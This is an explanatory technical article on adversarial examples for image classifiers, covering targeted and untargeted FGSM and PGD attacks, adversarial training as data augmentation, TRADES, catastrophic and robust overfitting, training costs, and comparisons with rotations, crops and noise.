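# Adversarial training as data augmentation, and the choice between untargeted and targeted attacks

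## What are adversarial examples, and what do targeted and untargeted attacks do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) show a picture that an image classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When a computed pattern, multiplied by 0.005, is added to the picture, the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. Lecture notes from MIT use the same pig and describe the added noise as imperceptible to the human eye.

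Security researchers call this an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model and leaves its training data alone. According to the OECD's summary, the 2025 attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists evasion as a main class of attack on predictive AI, alongside poisoning (which corrupts the training data) and attacks on privacy.

In adversarial training, engineers defend a model against attacks by making adversarial examples themselves and training the model on them with the correct labels. They have to decide which errors to look for. An untargeted attack searches for a change to the input that makes the model give any wrong answer, so for a photograph of a pig, any answer except "pig" will do. A targeted attack searches for a change that produces one chosen wrong answer, called the target class, such as "airliner". The two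 searches use nearly the same formula.

### A classifier and its loss

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, and returns one score for each of K classes. These scores, z(1) to z(K), are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k | x) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. For example, if a toy classifier with three classes, pig, cow and airliner, gives a photograph of a pig the logits 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the model predicts "pig".

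Training needs a single number for how badly the model did, and for classifiers that number is usually the cross-entropy loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a label y:

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

For the toy photograph, the loss of the label "pig" is 0.17. We can also compute the loss for wrong labels, which is 2.17 for "cow" and 3.17 for "airliner". A low loss means that the model favours that label. Ordinary training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the model's parameters until the correct labels have a low loss. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels.

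### The perturbation budget

The change to the image must be limited, because otherwise an attacker could paste in a photograph of an airliner. If δ is the change, the altered image is x + δ. The usual limit is on the max norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget ε is the highest value this norm may take. The images with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε form the max-norm ball of radius ε around x, which is a box with sides of length 2ε. A budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value change at once by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

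Kurakin and colleagues kept ε to 16 or less on the 255 scale in most of their experiments, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that ε also has an upper limit, because an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform gray, which no classifier could get right. For smaller ε, the max norm is a convenient but rough stand-in for "looks the same", since a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks unchanged but can lie far outside the ball.

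*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes can have an effect, using a model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of n values by the budget ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a fixed ε, the effect therefore grows with n. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values, so a budget of 8/255 can shift the sum by about 3,765 times the average weight. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are designed to behave fairly linearly because this makes them easier to train.

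### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies that reasoning to a whole network. The gradient ∇ₓL(x, y) holds one number gⱼ for each pixel value j, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For small changes the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the pixels:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

The attacker can maximize each term separately by raising pixel value j by the full ε if gⱼ is positive and lowering it by the full ε if gⱼ is negative. The change depends only on the sign of the gradient, not its size. With ε = 8 and gradients of 0.02, −0.5 and 0.001, pixel values of 120, 200 and 35 become 128, 192 and 43. The attack requires one gradient computation, which takes about as much compute as a single training step.

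To make the attack targeted, the attacker replaces the true label y with the target label t and changes the plus sign to a minus. Kurakin and colleagues explain that the attacker now wants p(t | x) to be high, and since the logarithm of that probability is −L(x, t), raising it means lowering the loss for t. Both changes are necessary, because a minus sign with the true label would make the pig easier to recognise, and a plus sign with the label "airliner" would push the image away from "airliner".

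Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size α. The straight-line approximation is accurate only near the point where the attacker computed the gradient, so PGD computes a new gradient after every step.

| | Untargeted: climb the loss of the true label y | Targeted: descend the loss of the target label t |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)) | x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)) |
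| PGD | xᵢ₊₁ = Π[xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y))] | xᵢ₊₁ = Π[xᵢ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, t))] |

Here x′ is the finished image, xᵢ is the image after i steps, and Π is the projection that brings the image back inside the budget. For the max norm, projection clips any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original back to the edge of its allowed range, and keeps all values between 0 and 255.

Kurakin and colleagues called their version of the repeated attack the basic iterative method. It started from the clean image and changed each pixel value by 1 per step. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is ten when the budget ε is 8. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the ball instead. When they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, more than enough to travel from the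 centre of the ball to its edge.

A targeted attack also needs a rule for picking t. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) use two rules. One picks a class at random, and the other picks the least likely class, which is the one the model gives the lowest probability for that image. They introduced the second rule in the physical-world paper to produce more interesting mistakes, not for training. ImageNet, the standard large photograph collection, has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so the model might instead mistake a dog for an airplane.

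All four formulas need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters, which engineers have when they attack their own model. None of the formulas guarantees an error. An altered image that the model still classifies correctly is strictly only a candidate adversarial example, although much of the literature uses "adversarial example" for these images too.

### Three ways to count errors

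Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a specified attack and budget are applied. Target success rate is the share of attacked images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so a figure means little without the attack's name. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8. It classified 56.1% of the images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Accuracy fell only because the search for adversarial examples improved. Every such figure is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack, which nobody can usually compute.

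A targeted attack can miss its target and still make the model wrong, so robust accuracy is not simply the share of images that fail to reach the target. In the toy pig example, a targeted attack toward "airliner" might change the logits for "pig", "cow" and "airliner" from 4, 2 and 1 to 2.0, 2.6 and 2.3. The descent works as designed, lowering the loss of "airliner" from 3.17 to 1.13, but "cow" now has the highest logit, so the model misclassifies the pig as a cow.

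Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly, and after a targeted attack it classifies 50 correctly, puts 30 in their target classes and puts 20 in other wrong classes. Its robust accuracy under that attack is 50%, and the target success rate is 30%. Reporting only the target success rate would leave out the other 20 errors and make the model look much safer than it is.

Published success rates can also use different denominators. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) counts an untargeted success only where the model was right before the attack, and divides by the number of such images. For targeted attacks, it divides by the total number of images. If the model in the example still gets the ten images wrong that it got wrong before the attack, the attack has overturned 40 of 90 correct answers. The untargeted success rate is then 44%, although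 the model now gets half of all the images wrong.

### Where the idea came from

By 2004, spammers were getting past simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages, but the study of adversarial examples in deep networks dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to see could make an accurate image classifier fail. Their attack was targeted. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), they chose a wrong label and used a general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for that label. They also tried training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, which helped somewhat, but Goodfellow and colleagues recall that the optimiser was too slow to run inside a training loop. FGSM, introduced in 2014, was fast enough for this. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinarily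 trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so it did not show how the network would do against a more thorough search.

Mądry and colleagues took up that problem in 2017 by writing down what adversarial training should achieve. The engineer looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of

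max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

which is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. The label inside is the true one, y, so the inner problem is an untargeted attack, and PGD is a way to solve it approximately. To see how good the approximation was, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, while granting that a few isolated, much worse points might exist. The defence had a price: a CIFAR-10 network that reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training reached 87.3% with theirs, and its 45.8% under twenty-step PGD was, in their own words, "still far from satisfactory". The targeted formula fits this scheme less neatly. Tramèr, Kurakin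 and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, remark that a step toward the least likely class tackles the inner maximisation only indirectly, since it lowers the loss of t and raises the loss of y only as a side effect.

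## How does adversarial training enlarge a dataset?

Adversarial training makes new training images by attacking existing ones. The program makes each altered copy during training and discards it after one use, so the stored dataset doesn't grow. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trains on 49,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. This produces 4.9 million altered images, or 100 versions of each original.

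### One training step

The engineer first chooses the budget ε, the attack's step size α and the number of attack steps n. Training then repeats the loop below, where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move at each update.

```
start with random weights θ
for each epoch:
    for each batch of images x with correct labels y:
        δ ← random values between −ε and +ε
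        repeat n times:
            g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the pixels
            δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
            clip δ to the budget, and x + δ to valid pixel values
        G ← gradient of the average L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
        θ ← θ − η · G
        discard δ
```

The attack and the training update use gradients of the same loss, computed with the same label. The attack changes the image's pixels to increase the loss, and the update then changes the model's weights to reduce it. If the attack makes the model label a picture of a pig "airliner", the update raises the probability of "pig" for that altered image. The original label is still correct because the perturbation budget is too small to make the pig look like anything else.

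The attack starts from a new random point each time an image comes up. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran only one attack per image per batch. A second would have doubled the attack computation, and the image gets a new starting point in the next epoch anyway.

### Why the altered images cannot be stored

An adversarial example is computed for particular weights, and training changes the weights, so the attack has to be repeated as training proceeds. This takes much more computation than generating all the extra examples once and saving them with the originals, as engineers can do with rotated copies.

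Test results from Mądry and colleagues give indirect evidence of how quickly adversarial images lose their effect as a network trains. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images and 86.0% on images that PGD had altered to fool an ordinarily trained copy of it. It scored 64.2% on images made to fool a second adversarially trained copy, and 50.0% on images made to fool the network itself. These results compare separate networks rather than early and late stages of one training run, but they suggest that adversarial images stored at the start would soon be little more useful for training than clean ones.

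Tramèr and colleagues added adversarial examples computed on fixed, already trained networks to those computed on the current one, because the model in training cannot weaken attacks computed from another network's weights. This helped against attackers who had no access to the model's parameters. Mądry and colleagues object that it is not an effective defence against attackers who do have access, since PGD run on the finished network still reliably finds adversarial examples.

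### Clean images, altered images or both

The loop above replaces every clean image with its altered copy. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) describes this as the standard method. The earliest versions of adversarial training also kept the clean images and averaged the losses on the clean and altered images. A third approach, TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), trains on the clean image and adds a penalty if the model's output changes when the image is altered.

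| Method | Loss for one image |
|---|---|
| Replace | L(x + δ, y) |
| Mix | a · L(x, y) + (1 − a) · L(x + δ, y) |
| TRADES | L(x, y) + β · D(f(x), f(x + δ)) |

Here a is a weight between 0 and 1, f(x) is the model's output for x, D measures how far apart two outputs are, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the model gives a clean image of a pig a probability of 84% for "pig". The mixed loss pushes the probability for the altered image towards 100%, whereas the TRADES penalty pushes it towards the same 84%. The other term in the TRADES loss trains the model to classify the clean image correctly.

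The attack inside TRADES also changes. It looks for the δ that maximizes D, which moves the output away from the model's output for the clean image and doesn't require the label. Zhang and colleagues point out that the penalty can therefore use unlabelled photographs. They had to start the attack from a little random noise because D is at its minimum of zero at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero.

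Raising β buys robust accuracy with clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, Zhang and colleagues got these results from one small network under a 20-step PGD attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy with a larger network and β = 6. In the same comparison, Mądry and colleagues' network, trained by replacement, reached 47.0%, and a mixed loss reached 45.9%. Mixing and replacing performed similarly, and TRADES appeared to be well ahead of both.

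The size of that lead depends heavily on other choices in the set-up. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, retrained both replacement and TRADES on a single architecture and tested them with a multi-targeted attack, which runs a separate targeted attack towards every wrong class and counts any resulting error. With the usual activation function, ReLU, TRADES led by 50.8% to 46.9%. With a smoother activation function, it led by only 50.5% to 49.8%, though its clean accuracy was also almost three points higher.

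Levi and Kontorovich train on clean and altered images together, but unlike the usual method, theirs gives the altered images of each class a separate label. CIFAR-10 therefore has twenty classes, including "altered frog" as well as "frog". At test time they merge each pair back into one class. Clean accuracy was 95.0%, close to that of ordinary training. They say they are not trying to match the best robust accuracy.

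### Why training on the worst image works

Whichever loss the engineer chooses, the update uses a single altered image as a stand-in for all the changes the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues' objective is a min-max problem: minimise, over θ, the average of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ within the budget. Changing the weights affects the inner maximum in two ways. It changes the loss at the worst image already found, and it may also make some other image the worst one. The update in the loop ignores this second effect. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, gives conditions under which it may do so. If the loss is smooth in θ and a single perturbation δ* is the worst, then

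gradient of the maximum loss = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

so the engineer can hold the worst image fixed and differentiate as usual.

A toy case with one weight θ and one pixel change δ shows why. Let the loss be θδ − δ²/2. For any θ, the worst change is δ = θ, which gives a maximum loss of θ²/2. At θ = 2, the slope of that maximum is 2. If δ is held at its worst value, 2, while θ varies, the loss is 2θ − 2, whose slope is also 2. If a poor attack stopped at δ = 0, the loss would be 0 for every θ, so the slope would be 0 and training would never change the weight. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the same failure, in which a bad solution to the inner problem gives a zero gradient and training cannot proceed.

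Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some points, and PGD may find a local maximum rather than the global one. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a non-differentiable point, and that a local maximum is still the true maximum within some smaller region around it, so the update at least makes progress there. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem "does not strictly apply" but that the method seems to work in practice.

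Another problem arises when two perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose that in a model with two weights, the loss has gradient (1, −2) under perturbation A and (1, 2) under perturbation B. A small step against A's gradient lowers A's loss by about 5 times the step size but raises B's by about 3 times the step size, so the maximum loss goes up. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), lowers both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) discusses this problem and a 2023 correction called Danskin's Descent Direction, which computes several adversarial examples and combines their gradients. The ordinary update doesn't correct for the problem. The best argument for using it is empirical, since the loss on adversarial images fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' runs.

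### What happens when the attack is weak

All of this assumes that the attack comes reasonably close to the worst image. Qin and colleagues tested how much that matters by training the same CIFAR-10 architecture with different numbers of PGD steps at a budget of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with the multi-targeted attack.

| PGD steps in training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
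| 1 | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 45.91% | 87.7% |
| 8 | 46.03% | 87.2% |
| 16 | 46.14% | 86.8% |

Training with one or two steps gave no robustness. Four steps gave nearly all the robustness available, and going from four to sixteen added 0.23 percentage points. The failure is hard to detect from clean accuracy, since the one-step network is only about three points below the four-step one.

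Tramèr and colleagues explain how a model can have a low training loss and no robustness. The loss on one-step adversarial examples can fall because the model now classifies everything inside the budget correctly, or because the loss surface has become so curved near each image that a single gradient points in a useless direction. The second outcome is called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. Gradient descent does not favor the robust solution, since both give a low training loss. Qin and colleagues measured the curvature as the largest gap, anywhere inside the budget, between the actual loss and the straight-line prediction from the gradient. The gap was on the order of 10 when training used one or two attack steps, and on the order of 0.1 when it used four or more.

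The resulting models can fail on perturbations that differ from those used in training. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images correctly classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM images, but 0.0% of PGD images. In *SORA* (2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues took a similar network, trained with perturbations of size 8/255, and attacked it with FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had fitted perturbations of roughly the training size and become vulnerable to smaller ones.

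This failure, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting, can happen suddenly. Pan recorded a run trained with the one-step FGSM attack in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the model continued to resist FGSM. In a rerun with more frequent checkpoints, the collapse took about 75 batches, and clean accuracy rose during it. By the end, the training attack was no longer useful, so the model was in effect training on clean images.

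Pan also explains why training does not repair the damage. He measured the loss along a straight line from an average of recent weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, while accuracy under PGD dropped by 69 to 77%. Updates follow the slope of the training loss, and the loss was nearly flat along this line, so the updates did little to move the weights back.

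One step can be enough when the budget is small, because over a short distance the loss is close to a straight line. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with plain FGSM had 74.7% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a budget of 2/255. Their accuracy was 61.6% at 4/255 and 0.00% at 8/255. The number of steps needed therefore depends on the budget, and the four steps in Qin and colleagues' experiment are not a general rule.

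### What it costs

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes one more of each. With n attack steps, a batch therefore takes about n + 1 times as many passes as in ordinary training: 2 times as many for FGSM, 8 times for the seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and 31 times for a 30-step attack.

Measured times can be lower than this count suggests. In *Ignition Phase* (2025), an epoch took 19.25 seconds with ordinary training and 123.85 seconds with 20-step PGD, which is 6.4 times as long rather than 21. Part of the difference may arise because some of the work in an epoch, such as loading images, does not grow with the number of attack steps.

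Qin and colleagues needed 36 hours on 128 TPUv3 cores (Google's machine-learning chips) to adversarially train one ImageNet network for 110 epochs with 30 attack steps. Their alternative took 7 hours on the same hardware. It adds the curvature gap to the loss as a penalty, which keeps the loss surface nearly straight, so two attack steps are enough to search it. At a budget of 4/255, its robust accuracy was also higher, at 47.0% compared with 39.7% for adversarial training.

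More recent work has focused on making one-step attacks safe to train with. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods using the same architecture and training schedule, with no outside data. On CIFAR-10, multi-step PGD training with a running average of the weights reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack in 7,027 seconds. LIET, a one-step method from 2025, reached 49.99% in 2,605 seconds. Other fast methods were unreliable. One called ELLE averaged 32.46% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that catastrophic overfitting occurred in only some of the runs.

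Pan's method addresses this risk. It takes one attack step from a random start and, like TRADES, penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and altered images. After each epoch, it tests the model with ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value, it resets the weights to their running average, which usually stays robust for some time after the current weights collapse. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but all four runs with it survived, averaging 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Each took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD training. Four runs are too few to rule out an occasional collapse, and Pan reports one failure that the held-out images did not reveal.

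Teymourian and colleagues adjust the length of the attack step instead. They compare the gradient before the step with the gradient at the altered image, most of which the weight update already computes. When the two gradients differ, the loss surface is curving, and the program shortens the next steps. It also draws a random step length for every pixel so that the model cannot fit one size of perturbation. The method adds almost no computation.

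Another way to save time is to attack only part of each batch. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks the images judged most informative and leaves the rest clean. On CIFAR-10, this cut training time from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, a 22% reduction, though the paper calls it nearly twofold.

Engineers can also start from a model that is already trained. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) starts from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, and reports that making one version of it robust on ImageNet took about 10 hours on a single A100 GPU. This figure can't be fairly compared with Qin and colleagues' 36 hours, which covered training a network from scratch. The method also needs a caption for every ImageNet picture, and generating these with the larger of two captioning models took about ten days on two A100s.

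## How does it differ from rotations, crops and noise?

Engineers enlarged image datasets with altered copies long before they used adversarial examples. As Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) recall in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their 2012 ImageNet network on shifted, mirrored and recoloured photographs. Such classical augmentation alters images by fixed random rules that don't depend on the model. Rajput and colleagues count adversarial training as data augmentation because it also adds altered copies under the original labels. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the copies.

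### Average loss and largest loss

In classical augmentation, the engineer chooses a range of changes, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees, and the program applies one at random each time it uses an image. Over many epochs, this lowers the average loss over the range, whereas adversarial training lowers the largest loss within the perturbation budget.

| Method | What training minimises, averaged over the images |
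|---|---|
| Classical augmentation | the average of L(θ, T(x), y) over random changes T |
| Adversarial training | the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε |

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 999 altered versions of a photograph and a loss of 5 on one other version. The average loss is about 0.105. If training halves the 999 small losses and leaves the loss of 5 unchanged, the average falls by almost half, but an attacker who can find the version with the largest loss still fools the model.

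The methods also differ in what they need and what they are for:

| | Classical augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the model | None: the same rules serve any model | The attack uses the gradient of the current model |
| Dependence on the label | The program usually ignores it when choosing a change | The attack usually raises the loss of the correct label |
| Cost | Small, and the copies can be stored | Several extra passes per image, repeated as the weights change |
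| Purpose | Accuracy on new, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |

Some methods fall between the two columns. MixUp, a form of classical augmentation, blends two images and their labels. *AROID* learns a separate augmentation rule for each image and revises it as the network trains.

### When the label stops being correct

Both methods keep the original label, which is safe only while the object remains recognisable. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a tight crop can cut the dog out of a photograph labelled "dog". If the changes are random, a few mislabelled copies have little effect on the average. A search for the largest loss is more likely to select mislabelled copies, because a good classifier has a high loss on an image that now looks like a cat but is still labelled "dog".

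This happens even at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on their most robust network, which then misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label those images, and the people were on average 25% less accurate on them than on the clean versions. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers, or one person with high confidence, gave the original label, which left 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

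The exact count is uncertain because only three colleagues judged the images, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that adversarial images fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. A small budget may therefore become less likely to preserve the label as defences improve. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training can produce invalid images too.

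### How far random noise falls short

The linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used, which adds up weighted pixel values, also shows how large the gap can be between the effects of a random change and the worst one. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or d = 3,072 values in total. Suppose the model chooses between two classes by the sign of its score, w·x, and its weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

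Random sign noise moves every value up or down by ε with equal probability. The score changes by ε(±w₁ ± w₂ ± …), and most of these terms cancel. The average change is zero. Its variance is ε²(w₁² + w₂² + …), so the typical size of the change is

ε‖w‖₂ ≈ ε√d ≈ 55ε

where the 2-norm ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The worst perturbation matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, as FGSM does, and nothing cancels. The score then changes by

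ε‖w‖₁ ≈ εd√(2/π) ≈ 2,451ε

where the 1-norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and √(2/π), about 0.8, is the average absolute value of one Gaussian weight. The worst change is larger by a factor of √(2d/π), or about 44, although both perturbations move every pixel value by exactly ε.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 8/255, random noise typically shifts the score by 1.7, while the worst perturbation shifts it by 77. A score of 20 stays between about 16.5 and 23.5 in 95% of random draws, but the worst perturbation lowers it to −57. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the chance that a random draw shifts the score by even half as much as the worst perturbation is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Training on copies with random noise would therefore almost never include a change that fools the model.

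Making noise strong enough to match the worst shift is impractical, because typical noise would have to move each value by 44 × 8/255, or about 1.4, which is more than the whole range from black to white. Rajput and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ford and colleagues in which training on Gaussian noise had limited success and needed particularly high variance to protect against attacks.

Random and worst-case changes also put different pressure on the weights. If the loss is the squared error (w·x − y)², it has an exact formula in each case:

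| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| Random sign noise, on average | (w·x − y)² + ε²‖w‖₂² |
| Worst perturbation | (\|w·x − y\| + ε‖w‖₁)² |

Noise adds a penalty on the squared weights, a result Rajput and colleagues trace to Bishop (1995). For the weights above and an image the model fits perfectly, this penalty is about 3, while the worst-case loss is about 5,900.

The factor of 44 depends on the weights. It would be 55 if all the weights had the same size and 1 if only one weight were nonzero. It is smaller for a model that relies on few inputs, because an attacker has fewer small effects to add up. Deep networks are not linear, so the factor does not predict the result for them.

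### How many random copies would be enough

Random copies might still work if there were enough of them. Rajput and colleagues calculated how many are necessary when a flat boundary separates two classes. They measure robustness by the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest original training image. They assume only that training finds some boundary that separates all the original and added images, so the guarantee has to hold for the worst such boundary.

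With no added images, a boundary can separate the classes and still touch a training image, so a tiny change to that image flips the answer. Preventing this takes at least d + 1 added images, where d is the number of pixel values in each image. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, that is 3,073. The same number is enough to force the boundary as far from the data as possible, but an engineer must already know the best boundary to place them.

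Random placement is far less efficient. Suppose that each copy lies at a distance r from its original, in a random direction, and that there are N copies in total. With probability at least 1 − p, the guaranteed distance is no more than

r · √[(2 ln N + 2 ln(1/p)) / d]

For d = 3,072 and p = 1%, a million copies guarantee at most 11% of r. Guaranteeing half of r would take more than 10¹⁶⁴ copies.

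The number of copies needed falls sharply if the noise is much larger than the distance the engineer wants to secure. When r is close to √d times the best possible distance, ignoring a logarithmic factor, a flat boundary can still separate the copies of the two classes with high probability. Ignoring constants, about d² copies of each image (9.4 million for CIFAR-10) then secure a fixed fraction of the best distance. If r is much larger than √d times the best distance, the copies of the two classes mix and no flat boundary separates them.

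Rajput and colleagues prove similar bounds for some curved boundaries. All their results concern the worst boundary that fits the data. Ordinary training may find a better one, so the results do not prove that noise must fail in practice. They also do not cover rotations and crops, which can change an image's pixel values by a large amount.

### Random and worst-case rotations

The effect of adversarial training might come from the kind of change it uses or from searching for the worst change of that kind. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) kept the kind of change the same and varied the search. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet.

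One group of networks trained on a random rotation and shift of each image. Networks in another group were run on ten such random versions of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This worst-of-10 method takes about six times as long as ordinary training. The strictest test applied a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift to each image and counted the image as correct only if the model classified every version correctly.

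| Training | Clean accuracy | One random change | Worst change on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random changes | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of 10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD on pixels | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random changes | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst of 10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

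On CIFAR-10, training with random rotations and shifts adds 56 points on the grid test, compared with 66 for worst-of-10 training. Random changes do much better here than noise does in the linear example, perhaps because a rotation and two shifts are only three numbers, which random draws can cover fairly well. On ImageNet, random changes add only 1.5 points, compared with 21 for worst-of-10 training. They also reduce clean accuracy by ten points there, while worst-of-10 training does not reduce it.

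Adversarial training strengthens protection against the changes its worst-case search covers, but that protection does not carry over to other kinds of change. On CIFAR-10, training on PGD perturbations of the pixels gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, accuracy on the grid test was 1.2% with this training and 26.0% without it. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts, the total loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

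Gradient steps are poor at finding the rotations and shifts that fool a network. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.7%, while taking the worst of ten random rotations and shifts reduced it to 20.1%. The loss has many local maxima over angle and shift, and gradient steps get stuck on them. Adversarial training on rotations therefore needs a different attack from the PGD loop that works for pixels.

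### Whether augmentation and adversarial training add up

An engineer can combine the two methods by cropping or flipping a photograph and then attacking the result. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 commonly includes random crops, so researchers have asked whether stronger augmentation would help further.

There was good reason to expect augmentation to help adversarial training, because it is a standard remedy for overfitting in ordinary training and adversarial training also overfits. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that long adversarial training makes a network less robust on new images, which they call robust overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 56.8% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD soon after the first cut in the learning rate, but finished at 48.6%. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, continued training reduced robust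 accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%. Robust overfitting is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse in one-step training, and it also occurs in training with multi-step attacks.

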